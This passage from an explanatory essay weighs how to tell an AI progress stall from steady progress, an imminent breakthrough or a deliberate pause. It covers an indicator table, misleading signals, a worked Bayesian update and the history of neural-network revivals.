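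The other indicators show less progress. Newman wanted reasoning methods to work on tasks without clear answers, but in METR's November tests, models could not design a useful AI evaluation. He wanted AI to handle work that doesn't fit into a chat window, such as planning a marketing campaign from a company's internal files. On GDPx, a test of similar office assignments, even the best model left most of the work undone. He expected fewer silly mistakes and better resistance to trickery, but agents still lose track of instructions. Adoption beyond enthusiasts is slow, and most American firms still don't use AI.

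Newman thought AGI within three or four years would need at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, and probably one that allowed continual learning. Nobody has announced a general solution to continual learning. One promising sign for new ideas is that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the initial training on text, said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex. Infobae reports that one of them credited Codex with key insights.

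By Newman's standard, the fast scenario is behind schedule. But an important prediction of the slow scenario has also failed, that problems taking people more than a few hours would be especially difficult for AI. OpenAI's agents now complete about a third of research tasks that take people four to eight hours. The indicator Newman considered most important, how much AI speeds up AI research, also looks more like the fast scenario. He doubted that outsiders could see this speedup, and the reports from METR and OpenAI have only partly proved him wrong.

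### Ten indicators and four possible worlds

The table shows how ten indicators would probably look after a year or two of a stall, steady progress, an approaching breakthrough or a deliberate pause. Some of the differences are only of degree, so a single row can easily mislead.

| Indicator | Stall | Steady progress | Imminent breakthrough | Deliberate pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per unit of training computation | Falls towards zero | Stays roughly constant | Rises | Hard to measure, because companies start few large training runs |
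| New records on unsaturated tests | None for a year or more | Every few months | Frequent, and in many subjects at once | Few or none in public |
| 80% time horizon on real work | Stays flat | Lengthens steadily | Lengthens quickly and catches up with benchmarks | Stays flat for the public |
| Share of AI research done without human help | Levels off | Rises gradually | Approaches 100%, including the choice of what to study | Stays below a limit set by people |
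| Effect of that share on the pace of progress | Close to zero | Roughly offsets the growing difficulty of research | Makes each year's progress larger than the last | Hidden, because people hold the pace down |
| Price of a fixed capability | Falls for a few years, then more slowly | Keeps falling | Falls faster | Keeps falling if work on efficiency continues |
| Revenue per unit of computation | Falls as rivals catch up and cut prices | Changes little | Rises | May rise at first, then falls if rivals catch up |
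| Investment | Falls after a delay | Grows with revenue | Grows as fast as suppliers can build | Continues if investors expect the pause to end |
| Productivity statistics | Improve slowly as existing AI spreads | Improve slowly | Improve slowly at first | Improve slowly as existing AI spreads |
| Gap between internal and released models | Shrinks | Stays at a few months | Widens, because companies use their best models for research first | Widens if only releases stop |

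The most useful indicator for telling a stall from a pause is how much better a company's internal models are than its released ones. A company that has only stopped releasing models may have several much better ones in reserve, which a stalled company would not have. If the company has also stopped training, this gap is less informative, and it is more useful to check whether small experiments still produce improvements.

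The first indicator shows no sign of a stall. Anthropic must be getting more from each unit of training computation, since METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the company's recent acceleration. Models were still setting records in the autumn, when GPT-6 Astra reached a time horizon of about a working week in METR's new tests. Results on real work were worse. OpenAI's figures imply an 80% time horizon of only about 16 minutes in October, hardly longer than in March.

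AI does a growing share of AI research. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that AI will do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Leading research under supervision is still different from doing it without help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), agents at OpenAI rarely did high-level planning, although researchers used them more at every other stage.

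The effect on the pace of progress differs between the two companies. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index. That is only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods and tests differ, but it is a reason not to treat Anthropic's result as typical.

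Prices and revenue also fit continued progress. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Todd found that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. World AI chip capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If these companies had kept a constant share of it, their revenue per unit of computation would have stayed nearly flat in 2024, risen about 40% in 2025, and been on course to more than double in 2026. Todd warns that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which may grow more slowly now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

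Investment was still rising in 2026. American output per hour is now growing about 2.5% a year, which would fit any of the four worlds, since a technology can keep spreading even after it stops improving.

The gap between Anthropic's internal and released models is wide. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and that these models accounted for the acceleration METR found.

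### False signals

Benchmark saturation is easiest to mistake for a stall. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. When researchers replace one with a harder test, the same models score much lower, and a newspaper could report the drop as a collapse. The remedy is to count only tests on which the best systems still have plenty of room to improve.

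A measure can also flatten because AI is improving in ways it doesn't capture. OpenAI's article reports that its base models' average prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity) on the company's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone following only this measure would have concluded in December 2025 that AI had stalled in early 2023. In the same period, METR's 50% time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 6 hours, largely because developers had taught models to reason, which does not lower their perplexity.

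OpenAI's prediction error then began to fall again and is below 0.8 for its newest models. The company attributes most of the improvement to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a small part to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

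OpenAI also predicts further transformative capabilities when the error reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. If a model reaches that range and can do nothing important that earlier models couldn't, this would be early evidence of a stall. But the prediction doesn't specify any capabilities, so OpenAI could count almost any impressive result as a success.

Disappointing products have misled observers too. When GPT-4.5 failed to impress people in February 2025, many took it as proof that larger models no longer helped. GPT-5 then used less computation for its initial training than GPT-4.5 had. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers a simpler explanation, which is that chips were limited and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run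 a hundred times the size of GPT-4's could have occupied around half of them for three months, when the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI therefore had a good commercial reason to postpone a giant model, whether or not it would have worked.

Even insiders can give a misleading impression. In April 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. He also promised much larger gains, so his remark made the company's next models sound better. The mathematical results of the autumn suggest his optimism was justified, but in April a forecast from someone selling the product deserved little weight.

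Some signals falsely suggest a breakthrough instead. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models were outperforming people on a reading comprehension test by 2018, yet were still useless for most tasks. Records from real work help to correct this, but researchers choose which tasks to give to AI, so the success rate can also rise because they choose easier ones. Evaluators could avoid this problem by giving each new model the same secret sample of past assignments.

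Researchers can run more experiments without making faster progress. Help Net Security reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired more computing power. The increase could have come from the added computing power, AI agents or both.

Productivity statistics lag by years, so a lack of economic change is poor evidence of a stall. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* lists several missing effects, including mass unemployment, a surge of new software and sudden economic growth. One reply points out that exponential growth looks small until shortly before it becomes large. If AI added 0.1% to an economy's output and that contribution doubled every year, it would be only 0.8% after three years, which statisticians could easily confuse with an ordinary good year, and nearly 13% after seven. The economy would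 look normal for most of that time, so the missing effects would count against a breakthrough only near the end.

Pauses create the opposite problem, because they can hide progress that has already happened, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

### An illustrative update

To illustrate how much a long period without progress should change our minds, suppose we start with a 20% probability that AI has stalled, and then 18 months pass without a new record on any unsaturated test. Suppose also that a gap this long has a 70% chance of occurring in a stall and a 10% chance otherwise. The 70% figure is below 100% because even a stalled technology can occasionally produce a small record, and the 10% figure is above zero because a shortage of chips or a change in testing could also cause a long gap.

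The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. The initial odds of a stall are 20 to 80, or 0.25, so the new odds are:

0.25 × 7 = 1.75

That corresponds to a probability of 1.75 / 2.75, or 64%. A person who started at 10% would end up at 44%.

Shorter gaps between records are weaker evidence. If new records arrive at a constant average rate in each scenario, the likelihood ratio after t months without one is 7^(t/18).

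| Months without a new record | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 12 | 3.7 | 48% |
| 18 | 7 | 64% |
| 24 | 13 | 77% |
| 36 | 49 | 92% |

Now suppose that all the leading developers had publicly paused for those 18 months. A gap in the record would then be likely even if AI could still improve. If the probability of a gap is 0.9 in a stall and 0.7 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, and the probability of a stall rises from 20% to 24%. If only one of several leading companies had paused, the others could still have set records, and the result would stay much closer to 64%.

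A suspected pause gives a result in between. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the companies have quietly paused, whether or not AI has stalled. The probability of the gap is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.76 in a stall and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28 otherwise. The ratio is 2.7, which puts the probability of a stall at 40%. One practical benefit of letting outside evaluators into AI companies is that they could rule out a pause as the explanation for the gap, by reporting that the unreleased models have set no records either and that researchers have kept trying.

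Multiplying the ratio by another large one every time another indicator turns down would count some evidence twice. If investors withdraw because they have noticed the lack of new records, the fall in investment is mostly the same evidence. A fall in the gain per unit of training computation would add more, since it could explain why the records had stopped.

### Why no short run of data can establish "never"

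Eighteen months without a record are as probable at the start of a five-year stall as at the start of a permanent one, so they can raise the probability of a stall but give no evidence of which kind it is. Suppose that one in ten possible stalls is permanent. In the example without a pause, the probability of a permanent stall rises from 2% to 6.4%, but only because a stall of any length has become more likely, and any stall still has a 90% chance of being temporary.

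A much longer stall would more likely be permanent, because most temporary stalls would have ended by then. If nine in ten stalls are temporary and half of those remaining end every ten years, a permanent stall would become the more likely explanation only after about 32 years without progress. By then, the nine-in-ten share would have halved a little more than three times, bringing it down to the one-in-ten share that is permanent. A different assumption about how long temporary stalls last would change the date, but 18 months or even five years would be too short under any reasonable assumption.

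Neural networks have recovered from two long periods of disappointment. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated his perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958, and most funders lost interest after Minsky and Papert criticised it in 1969. In 1985 a sceptic could have pointed to more than 15 years of neglect. The next year, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in an influential paper how networks with several layers could learn useful internal features by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each connection should change.

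Interest in neural networks faded again in the 1990s, when other methods did as well or better on many problems and were easier to use. Neural networks kept a few practical uses, such as reading handwritten cheques, but in 2011 most specialists in image recognition still preferred other techniques. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It learned by backpropagation, as the networks of 1986 had. The main differences were 1.2 million labelled images and two graphics cards made for video games, along with some improvements in technique.

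Earlier results correctly showed that neural networks worked poorly with the computers and data then available, but not how they would perform with thousands of times as much computing power and data. Some abandoned methods, such as the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s, never regained their place at the centre of AI. But a permanent stall would require every method to fail, including those not yet invented.
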